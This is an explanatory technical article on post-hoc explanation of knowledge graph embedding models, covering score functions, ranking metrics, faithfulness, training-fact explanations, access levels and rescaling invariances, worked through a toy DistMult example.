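# Explaining embedding models from outside: what the vectors and the score function can and cannot show

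## What is an embedding model, and what counts as an explanation of it?

An embedding model is a machine-learning model that represents each item, such as a database entity, a sentence or a photograph, as a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is called the item's embedding. A score function takes embeddings and returns one number that measures how plausible a fact is or how close a match is. Researchers developed most of the methods for explaining embedding models on knowledge graph embedding models, but text and image encoders have much the same design.

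A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each in the form (head, relation, tail), such as (Sauron, created, One-Ring), an example from *Veni, Vidi, Vici* (Sardina, Costabello and Guéret, 2024). Heads and tails are entities, relations are the labelled arrows between them, and a fact is often called a triple. These graphs can be very large. Freebase, a public graph of general knowledge, held about 1.2 billion triples and more than 80 million entities when Bordes, Usunier and colleagues drew test data from it for *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. The graphs are also missing many facts. More than 66% of the people in Freebase and DBpedia had no recorded birthplace, according to figures in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017).

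Link prediction is the task of filling those holes. In an example from *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, 2022), the graph contains (Barack Obama, born_in, Honolulu) and (Honolulu, located_in, USA) but lacks Obama's nationality. A person would guess USA, and a good model should give (Barack Obama, nationality, USA) a high score.

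The vectors start out random. Training adjusts them using true triples from the graph (the training facts) and false ones, which the training program makes by replacing the head or tail of a true triple with a random entity. Bordes and colleagues use a loss that is positive unless the true triple scores better than its false version by a set margin, and each training step adjusts the vectors slightly to lower the loss. Nobody assigns a meaning to any coordinate. An entity that appears in no training fact gets no vector. *Automated Materials Data and Knowledge Extraction using Machine Learning* (2026) still lists this as a limit of such models, along with workarounds that build a vector from the entity's name or from its surroundings in the graph.

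### Four score functions

TransE, the model of Bordes and colleagues, treats a relation as a shift. Adding the relation's vector to the head's should land near the tail's, so

score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

where ‖·‖ is either the sum of the absolute coordinates (L1) or the ordinary Euclidean length (L2), and the minus sign makes a higher score the better one. The design suits hierarchies: draw a family tree on paper, and "parent of" is the same step down the page everywhere. It suits other relations less well. When one head has many correct tails, all of them have to crowd around the single point h + r. Results in Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, fit that picture. For one-to-many relations in a set of Freebase facts, TransE put the correct tail in its top ten 17.4% of the time, against 46.7% for DistMult, the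 model they proposed.

DistMult multiplies where TransE adds:

score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₖrₖtₖ

Each coordinate of the relation weights how well the head and tail agree at that coordinate. The formula is simple enough to compute by hand, for example in a model with two coordinates and a person, Ana, whose citizenship is missing from the graph.

| Item | Kind | Vector |
|---|---|---|
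| Ana | entity | (1, 2) |
| France | entity | (2, 1) |
| Spain | entity | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Lyon | entity | (2, 1) |
| Spanish | entity | (1, 1) |
| citizen_of | relation | (1, 1) |
| born_in | relation | (1, 0) |
| speaks | relation | (0, 1) |

For (Ana, citizen_of, ?), France scores 1×1×2 + 2×1×1 = 4 and Spain scores 1×1×0.5 + 2×1×1.5 = 3.5, so the model predicts France. Ana appears in two training facts, (Ana, born_in, Lyon) and (Ana, speaks, Spanish), and each of them scores 2. Only the two countries compete as answers. (If every entity could, Ana would beat France with a score of 5, because pairing an entity with itself under positive weights gives a sum of squares.)

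DistMult has an obvious weakness. Swap head and tail and the product stays the same, so (France, citizen_of, Ana) also scores 4. ComplEx, which comes from Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, repairs this by using complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part (a multiple of i, where i² = −1):

score(h, r, t) = Re( h₁r₁·conj(t₁) + … + hₖrₖ·conj(tₖ) )

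Here conj flips the sign of the imaginary part, and Re keeps only the real part of the result. Because the formula conjugates the tail but not the head, the score can change when the two are exchanged. With a single coordinate and h = 1, r = i, t = i, the triple scores 1·i·(−i) = 1. Exchange head and tail, and the score is i·i·1 = −1. A relation whose vector is purely real still gives symmetric scores, so the model can handle symmetric relations such as "married to" as well as antisymmetric ones such as "older than". The formula also expands into four DistMult-style sums over real and imaginary parts, three added and one subtracted. Trouillon and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic graph of 30 entities with one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation, and DistMult got only the symmetric one right.

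ConvE, the model of Dettmers and colleagues, is a small neural network. It reshapes the head's vector and the relation's vector into two-dimensional grids, stacks one grid on the other, and slides a set of small filters over the stack, much as an image-recognition network does over pixels. A matrix then maps the filter outputs to a vector the length of an embedding, and the score is the inner product of that vector with the tail's embedding. All triples share the same filters and matrix. An outsider who has every ConvE embedding but lacks these shared weights can't compute any scores, whereas for the other three models the vectors and a one-line formula are enough.

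### Ranks, and what they leave open

To test a model, researchers hold back some true facts, hide the tail (or the head) of each, and order all candidates by score. The position of the hidden entity is its rank, with 1 the best. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, define it as

rank(h, r, t) = 1 + the number of candidates e with score(h, r, e) > score(h, r, t)

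so France has rank 1 in the Ana example and Spain rank 2. Rossi and colleagues count the candidates that score at least as high as t, including t itself, which gives the same number unless there are ties.

Some questions have several right answers. If a person holds two passports and the graph already records one of them, ranking that country above the other shouldn't count as a mistake. Bordes and colleagues therefore proposed removing from the ranking every candidate that would complete an already known fact. They called this the filtered setting, as opposed to the raw one. On FB15k, their benchmark of about 15,000 Freebase entities, filtering lowered TransE's mean rank from 243 to 125.

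The two standard summary numbers are Hits@k, the share of test predictions with rank k or better, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1/rank. MRR equals 1 when every correct answer comes first. It is most sensitive to changes near the top of the list. Slipping from rank 1 to 2 lowers a prediction's 1/rank by 0.5, while slipping from 2 to 3 lowers it by about 0.17.

That is reasonable for judging models, but less clearly so for judging explainers, the methods that produce explanations. Researchers often test an explainer by deleting the training facts it cites, retraining the model, and measuring how far the ranks fall. Lonardi and colleagues give an example with two predictions that both start at rank 2. If they fall to ranks 3 and 3 after deletion, the MRR is 0.33. If they end at ranks 2 and 4, the MRR is 0.38, even though the total drop is two places in both cases. Lonardi and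 colleagues suggest also reporting the mean change in rank, but warn that one outlier can dominate it.

A good rank also doesn't show what the model relied on. Many test facts in FB15k and in WN18, a benchmark of word relations, are training facts in reverse. For example, the test set may contain (s, hyponym, o) where the training set contains (o, hypernym, s). Dettmers and colleagues wrote a simple rule-based model that exploits such inversions, and it reached state-of-the-art results on both benchmarks. They recommended using FB15k-237 and WN18RR instead, which are versions without the inversions. An embedding model could score very well on FB15k by learning a lot about films and awards or mostly by reversing triples, and Hits@10 would be the same in both cases.

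### What people mean by an explanation

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) divides the demand for explanation into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a finished model. Any explanation an outsider derives from finished vectors is post-hoc.

Explanations also differ in scope. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call an explanation global if it covers the whole logic of a model and local if it covers a single decision. "Why does the model predict France for Ana?" is a local question, while "What does the model rely on when it predicts citizenship?" is closer to a global one. The explainers that Lonardi and colleagues compare all give local explanations.

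The term "black box" causes confusion in this field because it has more than one meaning. Guidotti and colleagues call a model a black box when people can't understand the reasoning behind it, and they set aside whether anyone may query it at will. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the term two senses: calculations too complicated for a human to understand, or a proprietary model. A large DistMult model on your own laptop is a black box only in the first sense, since it is hard to understand but completely open to inspection. Rossi and colleagues classify their explainer, Kelpie, as "local Black Box Explanation", yet one of its modules requires knowledge of the model's embedding mechanism, which they describe as treating the model as a transparent box. So readers can't tell from the label alone whether a method needs scores, vectors, training facts or the training code.

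The most important distinction is between faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. In the paper's example, a judge reads a model's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation.

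People can't judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlights, by design, have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

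The same problem arises with knowledge graphs. Rossi and colleagues write that explaining a prediction of Barack Obama's nationality with (Barack Obama, born_in, Honolulu) would increase trust in the model, while (Barack Obama, handedness, left-handed) would expose a reliance on spurious correlations. This is right only if the explainer is faithful. An unfaithful explainer that favours sensible-looking facts could return the birthplace even if the model relied on handedness, which would wrongly reassure the reader.

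Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explainer to be faithful everywhere, because an explanation only approximates the model. They ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no judgment. Those degrees have been hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because every test works through a proxy and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Sardina and colleagues found that research on learning from knowledge graphs had no agreed definition or metric of explainability.

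Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model, and that making the explanation more faithful or the model more accurate does not turn it into an account of how the world is organised. For example, if the France prediction depends on the Lyon fact, that is a finding about the model's vectors and doesn't establish whether being born in Lyon makes someone French, which depends on nationality law.

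### Why explanations cite training facts

For images and text, a common explanation is the heatmap, which scores each pixel or word by how much it contributed to the prediction. A heatmap is also easy to compute for an embedding model. In Ana's case, the two coordinates contribute 2 and 2 to France's score, and 0.5 and 3 to Spain's. The first coordinate puts France ahead by 1.5, the second puts Spain ahead by 1, and France wins by 0.5. These numbers are exact, but a reader learns nothing from them because the coordinates stand for nothing a person can name. Rossi and colleagues raise this objection against general-purpose explainers such as LIME and SHAP, which rate the input features of a prediction, since the inputs to a link predictor are three vectors.

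Coordinates are harder to interpret in real models than in the toy model, where born_in puts all its weight on the first coordinate and speaks puts all its weight on the second, so perhaps they mean "birthplace" and "language". Real models have many more coordinates (100 in the experiments of Yang and colleagues), and for some models the predictions don't determine the coordinates. Suppose that in TransE with Euclidean length, some triple has h + r − t = (3, 4), a distance of 5. The squared contributions are 9 and 16, so a heatmap shows the second coordinate as the larger source of error. If we rotate every vector in the model by the same angle, chosen so that this difference becomes (5, 0), all distances, scores and ranks stay the same, but the heatmap now puts the entire error on the first coordinate.

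That is worse than being unreadable. Jacovi and Goldberg identify a working assumption behind many faithfulness tests: two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. It follows that an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. By that standard, coordinate heatmaps for this version of TransE fail on faithfulness as well as on plausibility. (DistMult is more rigid. A rotation would generally change its scores, though shuffling the coordinates would not.)

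So explainers for knowledge graphs usually look instead for the training facts responsible for the prediction. People can read these facts, and the model learned its vectors from them. Rossi and colleagues note that an entity's embedding depends directly on the training facts that mention it, on its neighbours' embeddings, and on any weights shared across the model.

The score of (Ana, citizen_of, France) is a function of three vectors, and no training fact appears in the formula. Saying that the Lyon fact was responsible for the answer therefore means that training without it would have produced different vectors, and so a different answer.

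### Necessary and sufficient explanations

Rossi and colleagues turned this counterfactual into two definitions. Let G be the set of training facts and Train(G) the model trained on G with a fixed procedure. Suppose Train(G) ranks t first for the question (h, r, ?).

A necessary explanation is a smallest set X of facts in G such that Train(G ∖ X), the model trained without X, no longer ranks t first for (h, r, ?).

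Rossi and colleagues consider only facts that mention h. Lonardi and colleagues drop this restriction, which they consider part of the search algorithm rather than the idea of an explanation. Their definition also differs slightly in asking for a small set of facts whose removal worsens the rank of t as much as possible. These two aims can conflict. If removing one fact moves a prediction from rank 1 to rank 16, and removing another set of two facts moves it to rank 31, neither explanation is better on both counts.

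Several sets of facts of the same size may each break the prediction when removed, and Kelpie returns the first one it finds as the necessary explanation. One fact is often not enough. Rossi and colleagues expect that deleting (Barack Obama, president_of, USA) would leave the nationality prediction intact, because (Barack Obama, part_of, 109th US Congress) still supports it. A necessary explanation has to include all such redundant evidence. In a necessary explanation of two facts, neither fact is necessary on its own, because it would then have made a smaller explanation by itself.

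Taken literally, a sufficient explanation is a smallest non-empty set X of facts in G such that Train(X), a model trained only on X, still ranks t first for (h, r, ?).

This is hard to test directly because, as Lonardi and colleagues point out, a model trained on only two or three facts would hardly produce meaningful embeddings. Rossi and colleagues instead test whether the facts transfer to other entities. They take a set C of entities for which the model does not currently rank t first, and a set X of training facts that mention h. For each c in C, X[h→c] is the same set of facts with c in place of h. X is sufficient, in the transfer sense, if it is a smallest set for which Train(G ∪ X[h→c]) ranks t first for (c, r, ?) for every c in C. In their example, adding the false fact (Xi Jinping, president_of, USA) to the training data might be enough to make the model predict that Xi Jinping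 is American.

Transfer is a proxy for literal sufficiency, and the two can give different results. Lonardi and colleagues describe a small graph that links Paris to Europe through three located_in facts: Paris to Île-de-France, Île-de-France to France, and France to Europe. The whole chain is the natural sufficient explanation for placing Paris in Europe, but the transfer test can return only the first link because it is the only one that mentions Paris. They also note that Rossi and colleagues used ten entities for C, less than 0.1% of the entities in a dataset like FB15k-237.

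In a similar pair of tests described by Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers who work on text erase the words that an explanation marks as important to see whether the decision changes, or keep only those words to see whether it stays the same. Erasing a word requires one more query to the model, whereas erasing a training fact requires a new training run if the definition is taken literally.

A necessary explanation drawn from Ana's two training facts could be the Lyon fact, the Spanish fact, or both. Both facts score 2, so their scores don't settle which it is. To test the Lyon fact, we need to know where Ana's vector would end up after training without it. If we hold all the other vectors fixed for simplicity (full retraining would move them too) and write Ana's new vector as (a, b), France scores 2a + b and Spain scores 0.5a + 1.5b. France therefore stays ahead as long as b < 3a, which is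 true of Ana's present vector, (1, 2). The Lyon fact on its own is a necessary explanation if training without it would make b greater than 3a, but neither her present vector nor the score function shows whether it would.

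## What can an explainer see when it has only the vectors and the score function?

Finished vectors contain no record of how training produced them, so an outsider can't tell from them whether the Lyon fact explains Ana's predicted citizenship. How much an outsider can learn about such a question depends on what else they have access to. The table lists five levels of access, each of which includes everything in the levels above it.

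| Access level | Questions it opens | Explainers that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Score queries only | Which answer comes first, and by how much? What happens to the score if another entity takes the head's place? | Simple models, such as sets of rules, that imitate the answers |
| Vectors and score function | Which coordinates carry the score? What small change to a vector would flip the answer? Which entities lie close together? | Gradient and nearest-neighbour methods |
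| Plus training facts | Which facts could an explanation cite? How sensitive is the finished model to each of them? | Methods that search or rank the facts around a prediction |
| Plus training recipe | Would the prediction survive if training ran again without a given fact? | Retraining and post-training |
| Plus training record | How did each fact move the vectors in the run that produced this model? | Methods that trace or undo stored updates |

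Real cases don't always follow this order. Someone may know which public graph a model learned from but have no vectors. *Hakken* (2026) describes an explainer for roughly that situation. It queries the score function and needs no parameters, gradients or training procedure, but it does need facts, because it looks for candidate explanations in the neighbourhoods and paths of a graph.

### Scores without vectors

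FB15k has 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, which makes about 300 billion possible triples. For many models, an outsider can work out all the scores without querying every triple. Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, point out that DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and most other neural models end by taking the inner product of a vector made from the head and relation and the vector of the tail. The scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each head-relation pair and a column for each tail. If the vectors have 100 real coordinates, at most 100 rows are independent, and every other row is a weighted sum of those. An outsider who finds 100 such rows can work out any further row from 100 well-chosen queries, provided the interface returns exact scores. This reduces the total to about 2 billion queries.

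Even a complete table of scores isn't an explanation. *Interpreting Embedding Models of Knowledge Bases* (Gusmão, Correia and colleagues, 2018) trains a second, readable model to imitate the embedding model. The second model consists of weighted rules over paths in a graph, and it learns from the embedding model's yes-or-no classifications of many triples. Those classifications require a cutoff score for each relation, which developers choose using held-back facts. The cutoff is in neither the vectors nor the score function, so an outsider who has both can rank France above Spain for Ana but can't tell whether the model would classify either country as a fact.

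One version of the method, XKE-PRED, assumes "no other source of information" than the embedding model. But to find enough accepted triples, it swaps entities for their nearest neighbours among the vectors, which puts it at the second access level. The other version, XKE-TRUE, takes its paths from a graph of known facts. Gusmão and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of triples on which the rules and the embedding model agree. On NELL186, a graph of facts gathered from the web, XKE-TRUE reached 86.6% and XKE-PRED 77.0% at best. On their Freebase data, access to known facts did not raise fidelity, as XKE-TRUE reached 73.3% and XKE-PRED 74.4% at best.

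### Differentiating the score, or just calling it

If the score function is a known formula, an explainer that has the vectors can use calculus to work out how a small change to one of them would affect the scores. If Ana's vector is (a, b), France leads Spain by 1.5a − 0.5b. The derivative of the lead with respect to her vector is (1.5, −0.5), so raising a increases France's lead and raising b reduces it.

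An explainer that can only call the score function can estimate its derivatives with finite differences. Raising a from 1 to 1.01 raises France's score from 4 to 4.02, so the derivative of that score with respect to a is 0.02/0.01 = 2. A vector with 100 coordinates takes 101 calls, one for the original score and one for each coordinate. The result is exact for DistMult, whose score is linear in each vector, but approximate for a curved function. If the interface rounds its scores, a small enough step will seem to change nothing. In TransE with L1 length, every derivative is 1 or −1 (except at kinks), so the derivatives show whether raising a coordinate raises or lowers the score, but not which coordinate matters more. The method works only if the function accepts vectors, because an explainer that can submit only entity names can't change a coordinate by a small amount.

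The derivative also gives the shortest move that would give France and Spain equal scores, which takes Ana's vector from (1, 2) to (0.7, 2.1). Someone who knows the training facts can then score them with the moved vector. The Lyon fact's score falls from 2 to 1.4, while the Spanish fact's rises from 2 to 2.1. This is only a hint that the Lyon fact helped raise France's score, because the explainer chose the new vector and no training run produced it.

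### What the facts, the recipe and the record add

Explaining a prediction by its training data generally requires knowing that data, because the explanation divides credit for the prediction among known training examples. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, study several kinds of restricted access but assume throughout that the full training set is available. Testing whether an item was in the training data at all is a separate task, called membership inference.

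Knowing the facts but not the recipe changes the question. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that someone with the training algorithm can ask how much an example contributed to the model. Someone with only the final model can't go back in time, and should ask instead how sensitive the model is to the example. Their proposed standard for measuring this is further training:

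sensitivity to fact i = average of [ output after further training without i − output after further training on everything ]

The second term is needed because developers often stop training before the model has settled, so more training would change the output even with no fact removed. The average runs over random choices such as the order of the examples. Contribution and sensitivity can differ. For example, the Lyon fact might have moved Ana's vector towards France's early in training, while some other fact keeps it there now. The outsider also has to choose a loss and an optimiser for the further training, so the result partly depends on that choice.

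With the recipe, an explainer can run the literal test of a necessary explanation. For Ana, this takes three training runs: one without the Lyon fact, one without the Spanish fact and one without both. At scale, the test takes too long. In *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020) report that training one model on FB15k-237, which has some 270,000 training facts, takes about 15 minutes. Leaving out each fact in turn would take nearly eight years on their hardware, far longer than the "over 2 months" given in their footnote. Kelpie uses a shortcut called post-training, which relearns only one entity's vector but must also follow the model's own way of learning. Rossi and colleagues recommend writing model-specific code for each new model that Kelpie supports.

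Zhang and colleagues tested whether an outsider could explain a model's predictions by training a stand-in on the same data and attributing the predictions through it. This worked reasonably well when the stand-in came from the same architecture family as the target, even if its size differed. It failed when the architectures didn't match, even when they trained the stand-in on the target's answers. Their experiments covered several kinds of data and did not focus on knowledge graphs, but the finding probably applies there too, so it would help an explainer a lot to know that a model is DistMult. They also got informative attributions from untrained models, which suggests that such scores partly measure the data and the architecture, regardless of what the finished model learned.

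Nobody can reconstruct the training record from the finished model. Gradient Rollback, the method of Lawrence and colleagues, records during training how each fact changes the vectors of its head, relation and tail, and later subtracts those changes to estimate the model without that fact. With 100 coordinates and 270,000 facts, that means recording 81 million numbers. These are easy to store, but the developer has to decide to do so before training starts. A few saved checkpoints allow a coarser estimate of each fact's influence if the learning rates are also known.

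Greater access also changes what the explanation is about. Wei and colleagues observe that retraining provides information about the training algorithm, and tracing about one training run. The final-model setting focuses most on the model that people will actually use. More access is usually better, but a retraining result describes the models that the training recipe would produce, and the outsider's vectors come from only one of them.

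### What "black box" can mean

Papers use the term "black box" for four of the five levels of access. For Zhang and colleagues, black-box access means only queries. Gusmão and colleagues treat the model as a black box but look up neighbours among its vectors. *From Latent to Lucid* (Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes embedding models as black boxes, but its explainer, KGEPrisma, reads both the vectors and the training graph. Kelpie is also called a black-box method, and it needs the training recipe.

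A method that computes distances between embeddings needs the vectors, and it also relies on those distances meaning something.

### The same scores from different vectors

For DistMult, that second assumption is shaky. Choose a nonzero number aᵢ for each coordinate, multiply coordinate i of every entity by aᵢ, and divide coordinate i of every relation by aᵢ². Each term of the score then becomes

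(aᵢhᵢ) × (rᵢ / aᵢ²) × (aᵢtᵢ) = hᵢrᵢtᵢ

so no score changes for any triple, and no rank does either. The distances between entities do change. Take three entities x = (1, 1), y = (2, 1) and z = (1, 3). The distance from x to y is 1 and from x to z is 2, so y is the nearest neighbour of x. Now rescale with a = (4, 1). The vectors become x = (4, 1), y = (8, 1) and z = (4, 3), the distances become 4 and 2, and the nearest neighbour is z.

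Researchers often use cosine similarity to measure closeness instead. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it ignores their lengths. The same trick works on it with a different choice of a.

| Rescaling a | Distance from x to y, to z | Nearest by distance | Cosine of x with y, with z | Nearest by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 2 | y | 0.949, 0.894 | y |
| (4, 1) | 4, 2 | z | 0.993, 0.922 | y |
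| (1, 4) | 1, 8 | y | 0.976, 0.987 | z |

These are three versions of one model, and no test based only on scores could tell them apart. ComplEx allows the same change, with complex multipliers and |aᵢ|² in place of aᵢ². Some other changes don't affect the distances between entities. *Bilinear Scoring Function Search for Knowledge Graph Learning* (2021) reorders blocks of coordinates and flips signs to show that differently arranged formulas can give equal scores, and both operations preserve distances if they apply to all entities alike.

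Gradient methods have the same problem, because "the shortest move" depends on how we measure length. Under a = (4, 1), Ana sits at (4, 2). The shortest move that brings France and Spain level now ends, in the original coordinates, at (0.88, 2.64) instead of (0.7, 2.1). The Lyon fact's score falls by 0.24 instead of 0.6, and the Spanish fact's score rises by 0.64 instead of 0.1. The Spanish fact's score now changes the most, even though the model gives exactly the same answers. Each coordinate's contribution hᵢrᵢtᵢ stays the same in every version, including the "2 and 2" behind France's score, but no reader can interpret those numbers.

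TransE with Euclidean length behaves differently. The rotations that scramble its heatmaps leave the distance between any two entities alone. So does adding the same vector to every entity, which changes nothing in h + r − t. Neighbours therefore stay neighbours. In fact the scores determine these distances completely:

‖h − t‖² = ½ [ score(h, r, t)² + score(t, r, h)² ] − score(h, r, h)²

The bracket adds the squared lengths of r + (h − t) and r − (h − t), whose cross terms cancel, and the last term removes ‖r‖². For x and y above with r = (0, 2), the squared scores are 5, 5 and 4, which gives a distance of 1. In this kind of TransE, three queries are therefore enough to measure the distance between two entities without access to their vectors, whereas DistMult's scores do not determine that distance.

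Cosine similarity doesn't have this protection. Before any shift, y is closer to x than z is by cosine similarity. Subtracting (1, 0) from all three entities leaves every TransE score unchanged, but x and z then point in exactly the same direction, while x and y are 45 degrees apart.

### Does training pick one scaling?

The obvious reply is that nobody rescales a model after training it, and that training doesn't treat all the versions as equal. This is often true. Yang and colleagues reset every entity vector to length 1 after each training step when they introduced DistMult. The vectors (4, 1), (8, 1) and (4, 3) could never come out of that procedure. (Neither could the original x, y and z.)

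Other developers use regularisation, a penalty on large coordinates. Suppose a model holds x, y, z and one relation, (1, 1), and the penalty is the sum of all squared coordinates. For the first coordinate that comes to

6a² + 1/a⁴

which is 7 at a = 1 and about 96 at a = 4, and is smallest, about 6.2, near a = 0.83. For the second coordinate the best value is near 0.75. At that scaling y is the nearest neighbour of x, and the version with z as the neighbour loses heavily. Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski (2018), in *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion*, prove a general form of this for the family of models that includes DistMult as a special case: among all versions with the same scores, the penalty favours the one in which the factors behind each coordinate are equally large.

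So the reply justifies using nearest neighbours, but only by relying on the regulariser to set the scaling. The regulariser is part of the recipe, which an outsider at the second access level doesn't know. Lacroix and colleagues propose penalising cubes instead of squares, which would give slightly different values. An outsider can check whether all the entity vectors have length 1, which would be good evidence of a constraint, but a penalty is harder to detect from the vectors.

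Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show how much can depend on this choice. They study simple recommender models, which use the inner product of a user's vector and an item's vector to predict whether the user will choose the item. One common penalty applies to the users' and items' vectors separately and fixes all cosine similarities. Another applies only to the product of the model's two matrices, so any coordinate can be stretched in one matrix and shrunk in the other. Earlier work had found that models trained with this second penalty predict held-out data better. In one extreme case, a permitted rescaling makes the cosine similarity of every pair of different items zero, while another rescaling of the same model gives quite different similarities. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five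 known clusters, and found that which items appeared to belong together varied widely between rescalings they considered reasonable.

In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to training. If training keeps every vector at length 1, rescaling a coordinate will push some of them off that length, so the freedom to rescale disappears. The proof fails for special arrangements, such as when all vectors have the same squared coordinates, but a trained model is unlikely to produce one. Setting the lengths to 1 only after training doesn't help, because the rescaling has already changed the angles. Many text and image encoders do normalise during training, and their score is usually cosine similarity itself. Comparing texts by closeness is then the same as comparing them by score, so the DistMult problem doesn't arise.

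The first penalty selects a unique set of similarities, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best available in practice. *Do Similar Entities have Similar Embeddings?* (Hubert, Paulheim and colleagues, 2023) tests whether entities that are similar in a knowledge graph also have similar embeddings in trained models. It treats two entities as similar if the graph contains similar facts about them. For example, Bob and Julie share one fact out of five, that they play the guitar, and three of six two-step paths, such as living in a city in Germany. Hubert and colleagues compared each entity's closest matches in the graph with its closest neighbours by cosine similarity, using seven link prediction models, including TransE, DistMult and ConvE. Agreement between the two lists was limited, and it varied between models and, within one model, between classes of entity. In most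 cases it was unrelated to how well the model predicted links.

KGEPrisma depends on nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance. Wehner and colleagues report that switching to cosine made no meaningful difference, which is reassuring about the models as trained. But both measures used the same vectors, so the comparison doesn't test the rescaling problem. An easy direct test would be to rescale a trained DistMult model at random, confirm that its scores haven't changed, and run the explainer again. If the explanations change, they depend on something that doesn't affect the predictions.

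## Can a training fact's influence be estimated without retraining?

Retraining a model once for every fact in a graph the size of FB15k-237 would take years, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a fact's influence without retraining. One approach is to change the trained vectors slightly and check which other scores move along with the prediction, which measures how sensitive the score is to the vectors. The other is to use calculus to approximate what the vectors would have been without a given fact. This tries to measure how much the vectors depend on the data, which is closer to what a necessary explanation requires.

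### Shifting one vector

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, wanted to know which facts an attacker should delete to make a chosen prediction fail. The same calculation can serve as an explainer, since the most damaging deletion is a good candidate for the most influential fact. Their method takes the derivative of the prediction's score with respect to the head's vector and moves the head a small step in the opposite direction, which lowers the score fastest. It then rates every training fact with the same head:

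rating = score before the shift − λ × score after the shift

With the weight λ set to 1, the rating is the drop in the fact's score. The idea is that, during training, each fact pulls the head's vector towards positions where that fact scores well. If a fact's score falls together with the prediction's, the two probably pulled it in the same direction.

For (Ana, citizen_of, France), the derivative with respect to Ana's vector is (2, 1). Shifting her vector by −0.2 × (2, 1) moves it from (1, 2) to (0.6, 1.8) and lowers France's score from 4 to 3. The Lyon fact's score falls by 0.8 and the Spanish fact's by 0.2, so the method selects the Lyon fact.

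By this measure the Spanish fact also slightly supports France, because it pulls Ana's second coordinate upwards, which raises France's score. But it raises Spain's score more, so it does not support France's rank. An explainer that tracked France's lead over Spain would count the Spanish fact as evidence against the prediction.

For DistMult, the drop in a fact's score always equals the step size times the inner product of two derivatives, the prediction's and the fact's. Here those products are (2, 1)·(2, 0) = 4 for Lyon and (2, 1)·(0, 1) = 1 for Spanish. The rescaling problem therefore applies fully to this method. Multiplying the first coordinate of every entity by 4 and dividing that of every relation by 16 changes no score, but it changes the derivatives to (0.5, 1) for France, (0.5, 0) for the Lyon fact and (0, 1) for the Spanish fact. The products become 0.25 and 1, so the method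 now selects the Spanish fact instead of the Lyon fact.

The step size matters only for some models. DistMult and ComplEx are linear in the head's vector, so the derivative is the same at every head position, and a longer step enlarges all the drops in proportion. In TransE with L1 length, the derivative stays constant until some coordinate of h + r − t changes sign. ConvE passes the head through filters and nonlinear functions, so the derivative at the head's current position may be a poor guide to the score one step away. Rossi and colleagues give this as the reason the method did worse on ConvE in their experiments, mainly in the tests of sufficient explanations. But *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) found that the method's deletions did more damage to ConvE than to ComplEx on WN18RR. Each team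 wrote its own implementation, so the disagreement may come as much from code and step sizes as from the models.

### Many random shifts

Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024), in *LinkLogic*, replace the single calculated shift with a thousand random ones. LinkLogic does for paths in a graph roughly what LIME does for pixels and words:

1. Add random noise to the head's and tail's vectors, 1,000 times over. The amount of noise depends on how far each entity lies from others that the model treats as similar, such as heads that it pairs with the same tails.
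2. Collect candidate paths: single links that touch the head or the tail, and two-link paths that join them. A path's score is the average of −log(1 − p) over its links, where p is the plausibility, between 0 and 1, that the model gives the link. Keep the highest-scoring paths.
3. For each noisy copy, recompute the scores of the prediction and of every path.
4. Fit a weighted sum of the path scores to the prediction's score.
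5. Return the paths with positive weights, largest first.

The fourth step chooses weights βⱼ ≥ 0 that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ

where yᵢ is the prediction's score in noisy copy i and xᵢⱼ is the score of path j in that copy. The second term penalises large weights and drives most of them to zero, which keeps the explanation short.

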